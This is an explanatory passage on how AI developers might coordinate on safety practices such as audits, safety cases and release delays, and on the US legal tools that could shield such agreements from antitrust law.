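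Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman thinks companies can begin without it. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more confidence in its safety. He mentions independent auditors and safety cases (written arguments that a training run will be safe). In a separate September statement, OpenAI promised to develop common standards with other developers "with or without government support". The two men may have different kinds of coordination in mind. Companies can probably share testing and monitoring methods, particularly if anyone may use them, but a shared release timetable restricts competition much more directly.

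The government could protect an agreement in several ways:

- The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing, and the department can change its mind.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement lasts at most five years unless officials renew it, and they can also end it early.
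- Congress could pass an exemption for AI safety agreements. A new president could not revoke it, but it would have to distinguish a delay for testing from a delay that simply protects profits.

An American antitrust exemption would not cover European competition law, which applies to companies that sell in Europe. If Congress required every developer to wait 90 days, the companies would not need an exemption, because they would not have to agree on anything with each other.
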